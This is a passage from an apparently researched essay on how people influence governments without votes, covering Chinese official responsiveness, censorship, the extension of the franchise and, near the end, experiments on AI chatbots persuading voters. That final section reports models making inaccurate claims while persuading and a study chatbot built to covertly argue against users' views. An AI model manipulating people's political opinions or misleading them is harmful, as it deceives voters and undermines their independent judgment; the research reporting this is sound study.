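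About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, got only this request. In a second group, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that they would try to work out what they could do together. In a third, he warned that he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the fourth, he said he was a long-standing, loyal member of the Communist Party. The table shows the percentage of requests that got any reply, a public reply, and a reply with detailed information.

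| What the request added | Any reply | Public reply | Detailed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Both threats clearly made a reply more likely. The difference between their effects could be due to chance, as could the small effect of party loyalty. The hint of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand doubted it would have a detectable effect.

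Chen and colleagues had expected loyalty to help, partly because in selectorate theory rulers look after their supporters. But an ordinary party member is one of tens of millions, and a county leader can easily do without any one. The result fits the theory well if party members belong to the selectorate and only a few senior officials are in the winning coalition.

The threat to tell superiors worked because they could punish the county's officials. The writer's power therefore depended on the central state, which could remove it by ignoring complaints. The hint of collective action is harder to interpret. Officials may fear unrest because it would damage their chances of promotion, in which case this power also comes from above, or because protests disrupt their work and their opportunities to make money. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations. In both, people have some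 implicit control over officials they cannot vote out, because they can cause trouble.

However, the experiment measured only replies, which are much less than a benefit payment or a change in the rules. Protest has sometimes been followed by changes in national policy. In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The virus was already spreading despite the controls and the economy was suffering, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed. By then, people had lived with the policy for nearly three years, with no election in which they could reject it.

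### Replies without votes

Chinese officials often help people who make no threats. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 requests to the "Mayor's Mailbox" of Chinese cities and regions, asking about matters such as the minimum wage and business taxes. They got helpful answers to 43 percent. Similar studies in democracies had found rates from 14 percent, for Brazilian candidates asked about policy, to 78 percent, for American election officials asked about voter identification.

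Those studies asked different people different things. *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu, 2023) sent the same request to more than 6,000 cities, asking where to find information about starting a factory. Chinese cities answered 36 percent of requests, German cities 37 percent and American cities 22 percent. The Chinese cities were much larger, averaging 430,000 residents compared with about 60,000 in the other two countries, and probably had more staff. Even so, the results show that people in a democracy cannot count on better service from their city government.

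This is more likely because elections have little to do with answering routine letters than because Chinese citizens have about as much influence as Germans. Köhler and colleagues found no connection between response rates and voter turnout in German or American cities. *Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan* found that elected local officials were less likely to reply than appointed ones, and wrote shorter and worse answers when they did. Taiwanese voters choose local officials largely for personal reasons, so a good reply may win few votes.

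Distelhorst and Hou attribute the Chinese replies to the government's need for information. People in an autocracy may be afraid to say what they think, and local officials have little reason to report their own failures. Leaders can learn from the public's letters which policies are causing anger, but people will stop writing if nobody answers. This fits the finding that replies were more common in places with more strikes and less farming, where people probably expected more of the government. Richer local governments were no more helpful once the researchers allowed for these differences. Migrant workers and recent graduates got helpful answers at almost the same rate (46 and 45 percent), so officials do not seem to have been favoring an educated elite to win its support.

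If this explanation is right, the letters give the public some influence, but the government decides which complaints to act on based on its own priorities. For example, Chinese cities were 9 percent more likely to answer a letter about a factory for construction materials than one about a recycling plant, while German and American cities treated the two about equally. Officials may also reply mainly to impress their superiors. In 670,000 posts and replies from China, *Responsiveness in Flux* (2026) found that officials made more symbolic gestures when mayors were up for promotion, without offering better solutions.

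### Allowing complaints and stopping crowds

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Posts that attacked the government, its leaders or its policies were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring crowds together. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the study found that censors removed about 80 percent of posts about such events, whether they criticised or supported the state, and about 10 percent of posts on other topics.

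The censors removed even supportive posts, which they would have left alone if they had mainly wanted to protect the government's image. They also removed posts about a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops after Japan's 2011 nuclear accident. A crowd is dangerous to leaders whatever brought it together, whereas criticism from individuals can be useful to them because it shows which officials are failing.

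*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account of the censors' aims with research by Qiuqing Tai, who concluded that the Communist Party tends to ban news that "directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime". Tai studied orders to the news media, whose reports reach far more people than most individual posts, so both accounts may be right about different kinds of censorship. The posts King and colleagues studied date from 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power and tightened control of the internet. The researchers also could not count criticism that people were too frightened to write.

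In the county experiment, a hint that people might act together made officials more responsive, and collective action is also what the censors try hardest to prevent. People's influence therefore depends on how hard it is for the state to stop them organising, and it would shrink if automated surveillance made that easier.

### Whether democracies have different policies

So far, the evidence from China concerns how officials treat individuals. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared whole governments in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004). They used data on 142 countries from 1960 to 1990 to test whether democracies taxed and spent differently from non-democracies with similar economies and populations.

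The economists found little difference between democracies and non-democracies in economic and social policy, including spending on education and pensions. But non-democracies were more likely to torture and execute people, censor the press and restrict religion. They concluded that democracy mainly affects policies that limit competition for public office, and that theories of government spending should give less weight to voting.

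Pensions are a good test because old people vote at high rates, so they might be expected to get more from a democracy. In *Social Security and Democracy* (2001), the same three economists found that democracies spent, if anything, a smaller share of national income on pensions than similar non-democracies. Democracies were also more likely to cap the payroll tax that pays for pensions, which helps high earners. Both kinds of government were equally likely to design pensions that encouraged people to retire.

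Later studies have found larger effects of democracy on people's lives. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, when some recovery is likely anyway, so the researchers compared them with countries whose economies had recently followed a similar path. They estimated that 25 years after a country became democratic, its income per person was about 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. That amounts to less than one percentage point of extra growth a year, which would be easy to miss in any single country. The true effect could be larger, because autocracies seem to exaggerate their growth. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about a third.

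The evidence on health is more mixed. In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), Michael Ross pointed out that many studies had left out autocracies with good health records because those countries' data were incomplete. When he corrected for this, democracy had little or no effect on child deaths. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but the money seemed to go mostly to people on middle and high incomes.

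Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) compared babies born to the same African mothers before and after their countries became democratic, and found that infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about an eighth. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2019) found that ten years after a country became democratic, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was about 3 percent higher on average.

### How both sets of findings could be right

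The researchers disagree partly because some compared different countries and others followed the same countries over time. Suppose that one dictatorship spends 20 percent of national income on social programmes to keep workers quiet, while another country spends 12 percent under a dictator and 15 percent after it becomes democratic. The democracy spends less than the dictatorship, even though becoming democratic raised its own spending by a quarter. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2015) followed countries over time and found that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16 percent in the long run, but had no consistent effect on inequality.

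Following a country over time has its own weakness, because something else may change when the country becomes democratic. A peace deal, for instance, could bring both elections and growth. Old differences between countries, such as a pension system that a long-dead ruler created, are more likely to distort the results of Mulligan and colleagues' method.

Budgets can also stay the same while the results improve. A government could spend 4 percent of national income on a few hospitals in the capital, or on clinics across the country. Mulligan and colleagues would have recorded the same policy in both cases, but Kudamatsu might have found fewer infant deaths with the clinics. In Brazil, too, a good part of the voting machines' benefit came from a change in which mothers got care.

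Another explanation, from selectorate theory, is that "autocracy" is too broad a category. A ruling party that needs the support of many workers may fund schools and pensions much as an elected government would, while a dictator who depends on a dozen officers may fund almost nothing. Averaging the two could hide a large difference between democracies and the worst autocracies.

These explanations are consistent with both a small average difference in spending and a real gain in growth and health. They do not show that elections alone produce the gain, because countries that get free elections usually also get freer newspapers and stronger courts.

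### How much elections add, and on what

Democracies and autocracies differ most clearly in repression. Part of this difference is true by definition, because a country that jails opposition candidates and closes newspapers cannot hold a free election. But democracies also torture criminal suspects less often, even though a government could torture them and still hold free elections.

Protection from repression also gives people more control over everything else the government does, because they can say what they want, find others who agree and organise without asking permission. In an autocracy, a close match between opinion and policy may be weak evidence of popular control, because people hide their views and the government limits which views count. Rory Truex found that delegates to China's national legislature made proposals that reflected what their constituents wanted, but avoided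 sensitive subjects such as political reform. He calls this "representation within bounds".

Elections seem to matter most when a government's failure is severe and easy to see. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions while local officials reported huge harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. India has had no comparable famine since independence, because its leaders would have faced hostile newspapers and then angry voters if they had allowed one.

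But Sen and Jean Drèze also calculated, in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, about as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in China's famine. Those people died a few at a time, from poverty, bad water and poor health care, and their deaths seldom decided an election. China had no free elections but had done more to provide basic health care in its villages. Indian voters often removed governments, but the next one usually left village clinics much as they were.

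## History: when states needed their people

People who cannot vote still have some power over a government that needs their work, taxes or obedience. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helps explain how people gained public schools and the vote. Their co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. There is a good deal of historical evidence for this claim, but plantation owners also needed their slaves and still treated them brutally.

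### War, taxes and bargaining

The classic account of why European rulers bargained with their people is the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). For centuries these rulers were nearly always at war or preparing for it, and they had to get soldiers, money and food from other people. They could seize some of what they needed, but that took troops and often set off revolts. Bargaining was often easier, so rulers accepted assemblies, courts and limits on their power in exchange for steady supplies. Ordinary people gained a larger part in this bargaining when states stopped hiring mercenaries and began conscripting their own populations, as France did on a huge scale from 1793.

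Tilly thought war brought rights in some states but not in others. Dutch rulers had to consult merchants because they depended on their money, which the merchants could hide or move abroad. Russia had few merchants and a lot of land. Its tsars raised armies by giving landlords control over the peasants, and serfdom grew harsher. The tsars needed peasants at least as much as Dutch rulers needed merchants, but peasants tied to an estate were much less able to refuse.

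In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi asked why people pay taxes they could evade. Suppose a trader owes $1,000, inspectors check one trader in fifty, and anyone they catch pays double. Cheating costs $40 on average, so a selfish trader would cheat. Levi argued that many people pay anyway, as long as they trust the government to keep its promises and believe that others are paying too. She called this "quasi-voluntary" compliance, because the government still punishes some of those who refuse. Taxpayers can therefore influence a king without organising, since he collects less if he breaks his promises. Levi used this idea to explain why English monarchs, who needed Parliament's consent, became better at raising money than French monarchs, who faced fewer constraints.

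Modern governments depend less on this goodwill. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied audits of Danish taxpayers and found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks reported to the government, but a lot on income that people reported themselves. A worker whose employer deducts the tax can hardly refuse to pay it in protest.

Taxes can still lead people to ask for more say. For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a Congolese city whose government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before. In the taxed neighbourhoods, the share of people who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, an increase of nearly a third. This is good evidence for half of Tilly's bargain, that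 people who pay make demands, but the experiment did not test whether the government met them.

### Why an elite might give away the vote

Bargains over taxes explain assemblies of property owners better than they explain votes for the poor, who had little to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave the poor the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could instead hand out money and keep their power, but the poor would know that the money would stop once the threat of revolution passed. Extending the vote is a more believable promise of redistribution because it is hard to reverse, and a poor majority can use it to keep demanding redistribution.

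The argument is easier to follow with an invented society of ten rich people, who earn $100,000 a year, and 90 poor people, who earn $10,000. The highest tax the government can collect and redistribute would raise each poor person's income to $15,000 and cut each rich person's to $55,000. A revolution would leave the rich with nothing but would destroy so much that each poor person would get only $13,000 a year. The poor can revolt only in some years, such as after a lost war or during a slump.

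Assume that everyone values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, which makes an income of $1 a year for ever worth $10. Revolution is then worth $130,000 to a poor person, and the vote is worth $150,000. If the elite keeps power and pays only in years when the poor could revolt, a poor person can expect:

**Value of temporary payments = $15,000 + 9 × ($10,000 + q × $5,000)**

Here *q* is the chance that the poor will be able to revolt in any later year.

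| What a poor person gets | Revolt possible one year in ten | Revolt possible eight years in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary payments | $109,500 | $141,000 |
| Revolution | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| The vote | $150,000 | $150,000 |

If the poor can seldom revolt, they gain more from revolution than from temporary payments, so the elite has to give them the vote or lose everything. If they can revolt most of the time, they can count on being paid, so the elite can keep its power. The theory therefore implies, surprisingly, that a permanently well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote.

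Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but did not become a democracy until 1919. The example is awkward because German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from the 1870s. However, that parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote.

Russia provides a better test. In 1864 the tsar's government set up local assemblies and gave peasants a larger share of the seats in some districts than in others. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues found that peasants got a smaller share where they had rebelled more often. The model predicts this, although officials may simply have been reluctant to give seats to rebels.

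In the original paper, the elite always extends the vote when *q* is below a single cut-off. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected this result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses. The invented society illustrates one problem with a single cut-off. If the poor can revolt three years in ten, a lifetime of temporary payments is worth $118,500, which is too little to prevent a revolution. But if the poor expect to get the vote the next time they can revolt, they will accept a payment now, because the payment and the later vote are together worth about $141,500. The elite is then tempted to pay and postpone the vote. If it always did so, the poor would stop believing the vote was coming. In this example, the elite has no reliable rule to follow when *q* is between one in nine and five in nine.

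The model also makes revolution easier than it is in reality. Every attempt succeeds, and the rebels can deny a share to anyone who stayed at home, which removes the free-riding that Olson thought would keep large groups from acting together. The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back, but France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 and took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850.

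### Whether fear of revolution widened the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known evidence is a remark by Earl Grey, the British prime minister whose government passed the Reform Act of 1832. Grey said that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) traces the remark to a speech of November 1830 and argues that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, such as universal suffrage, not a revolt. This reading fits the speech, but Grey warned in the same passage against "sudden change and violent disturbance", so he may not have sharply separated electoral change from revolt.

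Statistical tests are more useful than a politician's choice of words, but unrest and reform in the same country can have the same causes. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) therefore counted revolutions in other countries. A revolution in Paris would have worried a Danish minister, but Danish politics had not caused it. In 1848 Denmark's king agreed to a constitution after news of the revolutions in France and Germany arrived.

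The main data cover 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938. One more revolution abroad raised the share of people allowed to vote by just under two percentage points that year, leaving aside rules that excluded women. Most of any increase carried over to the next year, so an extra revolution every year would eventually have raised the share by about 33 points. In a separate test of when countries passed major voting reforms, one more revolution increased the odds of a reform by 108 percent. That would raise a 4 percent yearly chance of reform to about 8 percent. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* puts the increase in the odds lower, at 75 percent.

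Nearby revolutions had a larger effect than distant ones, which suggests that the result reflects more than a Europe-wide change of mood. But a nearby revolution can encourage reformers as well as frighten their opponents, and the figures can't be used to tell these two effects apart.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked for evidence that fear of revolution influenced a single British election. English farm labourers rose up in the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831. The House of Commons then approved the first version of Grey's reform bill by one vote, 302 to 301, and Grey called an election that was in effect a referendum on it. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

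Each additional riot nearby raised the share of seats won by Grey's Whigs and their allies by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before. Their average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and the riots could account for about half of the increase. Rioters may have been more active in places that were turning towards reform anyway, so Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the riots began before spreading along the roads. This method gave effects two to five times as large.

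Such a large gap between two estimates of the same effect is a reason for caution. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes it to the assumption that every riot had the same effect everywhere. In his reanalysis, the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots got the bill passed nor the claim that fear of revolution led people to vote Whig. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a study of the one-vote division in the Commons, found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform mattered, and that violence had some influence in towns but none in the countryside.

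The 1832 act fits the theory poorly in another way, because the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority is worthless as a promise. The 1867 act fits the theory better. It followed riots in London's Hyde Park and a sharp economic downturn, and it gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

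### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

A state fighting a total war needs almost everyone, so ordinary people should be able to demand the most from it then. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that taxes on the highest incomes and largest inheritances rose steeply in countries that fought the world wars with mass armies, and much less in countries that stayed out. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

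The right to vote made little difference to these rates. France had elected its parliament by universal male suffrage since the 1870s but had no general income tax until the First World War. Scheve and Stasavage think that mass conscription changed what people considered fair, because if the state could take poor men's sons, it seemed unfair to spare rich men who stayed at home and profited from the war from heavy taxes. They add that this argument became less persuasive as armies became smaller and more technical, which may be one reason top tax rates have fallen since the 1970s.

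Military service is less consistently linked to the vote. In one of Aidt and Jensen's models, being at war raised the share of people allowed to vote by about four percentage points, but in the other it had no clear effect on the timing of reforms. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was sending conscripts of that age to Vietnam. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but the 1919 reforms gave only a small minority of Indians the vote.

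### Elites with reasons of their own

Some elites may have widened the vote because they expected to benefit. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), by Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, gives one such account. As in selectorate theory, politicians who need few supporters pay them in cash, and those who need many offer public goods. Lizzeri and Persico add that the rich may prefer the public goods. Suppose that only 100 rich people can vote, and that the government has $1,000, enough for a sewer worth $15 to everyone in town. Parties instead promise almost $20 in cash to each of 51 voters. A rich voter who doesn't know who will be among the 51 can expect about $10, less than the sewer would be worth to them.

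If 900 poor people then get the vote, the cash is only enough to give each member of a majority about $2. A candidate who promises the sewer now wins the election, and each rich voter gets $15 instead of $10. Most of the elite can therefore favour a wider vote even if they don't fear a revolt or need anything from the poor. Lizzeri and Persico connect this to nineteenth-century Britain, where crowded towns needed clean water and drains, and local spending on public health grew as more people could vote.

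Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby offer another account in *Partisan Competition, Growth, and the Franchise* (2005), in which factory owners and landowners within the elite want different economic policies. A party that represents the factory owners may give workers the vote to gain allies against the landowners.

Acemoglu and Robinson considered party rivalry as an explanation for the 1867 act, which the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli steered through Parliament. They point out that the act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. It is therefore unlikely that Disraeli was simply trying to gain the support of new voters. But he may have preferred a reform he controlled to one the Liberals would write, and both parties may have thought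 public protest made reform inevitable. Rivalry could therefore explain who got the vote even if a reform passed because politicians feared unrest.

Neither explains British women's suffrage very well. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that it came mostly from a change in social values, since votes for women posed little threat to the property of the rich.

### Schools that taught obedience

Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's research on mass schooling to support the idea that states invest in people because they need them. Her research does show that states needed their people, but what they needed was largely obedience.

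Paglayan's *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) covers 109 countries over 200 years and finds that states typically began to run primary schools almost a century before they became democratic. In three-quarters of the countries, most children already had access to a school when democracy arrived. On average, becoming democratic did little or nothing to raise enrolment. Her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) finds that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars and other internal conflicts. Frightened elites hoped that schools would teach the children of rebellious families to respect authority. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, schooling expanded more in the provinces that had rebelled.

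In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that fears revolt has to give the poor money or power. The governments Paglayan studied instead used schools to try to change what the next generation would want, which is the form of power Lukes described. Some of those children may later have used their literacy to organise against the government, but governments could teach them without giving them the vote.

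Land reform could also keep people quiet without giving them power. As communists were winning in China, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the resulting equality reduced unrest and helped both governments put off democracy for decades.

### People who were needed and had no say

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that being needed can make people less free. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand high wages, so landowners have the most to gain from forcing them to stay.

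The Black Death made workers scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. In England, wages rose despite laws meant to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. Historians still disagree about why the outcomes differed. Peasants in the west may have had stronger village communities and more towns to escape to, while eastern landlords had more help from the state.

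In the United States, slaveholders held nearly four million people in 1860, and the cotton many of them grew made up more than half of the country's exports. Few workers anywhere mattered more to an economy, and slaveholders responded by guarding them, making it a crime in many states to teach them to read, and finally going to war to keep them. About 180,000 Black soldiers then fought for the Union, which strengthened the case for the 1870 constitutional amendment banning racial discrimination in voting. But in the 1890s Southern states were taking the vote away from Black citizens again, even though landowners there still needed their labour.

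A ruler's need for workers can lead to concessions or to repression. If a general strike would cost the ruler $100 million and has a one in five chance of happening, preventing it is worth up to $20 million, which the ruler can spend on higher wages or on police. If the workers become twice as valuable, the ruler has twice as much reason to do either. Which is cheaper depends on whether the workers can leave, hide what they produce, or act together, and on whether the police will obey.

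### Oil and the need for taxes

Oil states need less from their taxpayers than other states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Ross suggested that oil-rich governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. Oil also brings in money without drawing many people into the skilled jobs and cities where they might organise.

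Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia, for example, was already undemocratic before it had oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and checked whether they became less democratic as their oil income grew. In general they did not, and some results linked higher oil income to more democracy.

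Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit, so rulers had less to spend. Then many governments took over their oil industries. When Andersen and Ross reran the analysis for the years after about 1980, they found that oil did make countries less likely to become democratic. Their explanation is sensible, but they chose the dividing line after seeing a result they disagreed with, so their finding is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

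Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even make democracy easier for the rich to accept, because they have less to fear from poor voters if oil can pay for schools and pensions. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, democracy then costs the elite less. Venezuela fits this argument, since it held competitive elections from 1958 while relying largely on oil. But its democracy broke down after 1999 under Hugo Chávez and his successor, who used oil money to reward supporters.

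Norway was a democracy long before it had oil. Parliament gained control over the government in 1884, nearly all men could vote from 1898 and women from 1913, and companies found the first big oil field in 1969. The state saves its oil income in a fund and aims to spend about 3 percent of it each year. Norwegian voters have kept their power and a great deal of say over the money. But the fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes cover most of the rest. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can handle a windfall, but the state has always needed its people's taxes.

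### Gaining rights and keeping them

States' need for their people seems to have helped those people gain rights mainly where they could refuse to cooperate. Merchants could move their money and workers in capital cities could riot, but serfs had few such options. Even where people could refuse, the state's need for them was only one cause among several, since elites sometimes widened the vote for their own advantage.

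It is less clear that people keep their rights only while the state needs their help. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote is valuable because it lasts after the danger of revolt has passed. If people expected to lose it as soon as the elite felt safe, it would be no better than a temporary payment. The model assumes that the vote lasts but does not explain why. Still, many states have come to need their people less in some respects without taking away their votes. The United States ended conscription in 1973, France stopped calling up conscripts in 2001, and Germany suspended its draft in 2011.

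Retired people are an even clearer case of a group keeping its rights after the state stops needing its labour. Few of them work and none will be called up, yet they vote at high rates, and pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Some of this may be due to support from younger people, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But it does not follow that everyone could keep their rights if the state stopped needing everyone's labour. No state has yet stopped needing the work, taxes and military service of nearly all its people.

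Black Southerners' work did not protect their votes once they had lost federal protection. Day to day, rights may therefore depend less on the state's need for workers than on its need for people who will carry out orders. A government that wants to cancel an election needs police who will clear the streets and officials who will keep working. Bahrain's monarchy depends less on its own citizens for this because it recruits many of its police from Pakistan and other countries. In 2011, when a large part of the population joined protests for a greater say in government, the monarchy put the protests down with help from those police and from Saudi and Emirati troops.

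## What AI has measurably changed so far

By late 2026, researchers had tested AI's effect on voters' opinions in experiments with tens of thousands of people. They had much less evidence, and on some questions almost none, about how AI affects messages to officials, public consultations and the state's dependence on its citizens.

### How well chatbots change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with a policy statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked again after a chat of about nine minutes with an AI model trying to persuade them. The average version moved opinion 9.4 points more than in a control group. Chatting was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent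 of the effect remained a month later.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than one point. This partly matches *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

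Many of the models' claims were wrong. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of them accurate overall, but the accuracy of a 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. False claims do not seem to explain the models' success, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

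Voters' views of well-known candidates moved less. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that lasted a month. Political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one point. In Massachusetts, a similar chat about legalising psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than ten points, probably because people had heard far less about that question than about Trump. Lin and colleagues also tested candidates in Canada and Poland, and in all three countries models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing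 candidates.

AI is now better at persuasion than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so the advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver.

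Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chat with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not those that got the most signatures, so experiments on opinion may predict people's actions poorly.

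### From an experiment to an election

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics, whereas a voter can close the chat window. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly switched some participants to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever an opportunity arose in conversation. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income.

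| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The one-point shift could easily be due to chance. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely. Rarity was only part of the reason for the small effect, because a passing remark is much weaker than a long argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as others and changed their minds no more. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

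A determined company might have a larger effect by training a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects.

The gap between an experiment and an election is easier to see as a product:

**Votes changed = voters × share reached × share persuaded × share who stay persuaded**

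Suppose a campaign gets 5 percent of 10 million voters to talk with its chatbot, the conversation changes 3 percent of their votes, and a third of those changes last until election day. The campaign gains 5,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. Experiments provide estimates of the last two figures, but the share of voters reached can vary far more than either. A rival campaign with its own chatbot could also cancel some of the gain.

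The available figures suggest that few chatbot conversations are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data from April and May, found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20 percent in states holding primaries. Only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice. Users of other chatbots may behave differently, and even a tiny share of a huge number of conversations can include many voters.

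NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found voters turning to chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. A chatbot's answer could matter most in these races, because the voter knows little else about the candidates. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots have given voters wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates. There is still no good estimate of how many votes chatbots changed in the 2026 midterms.

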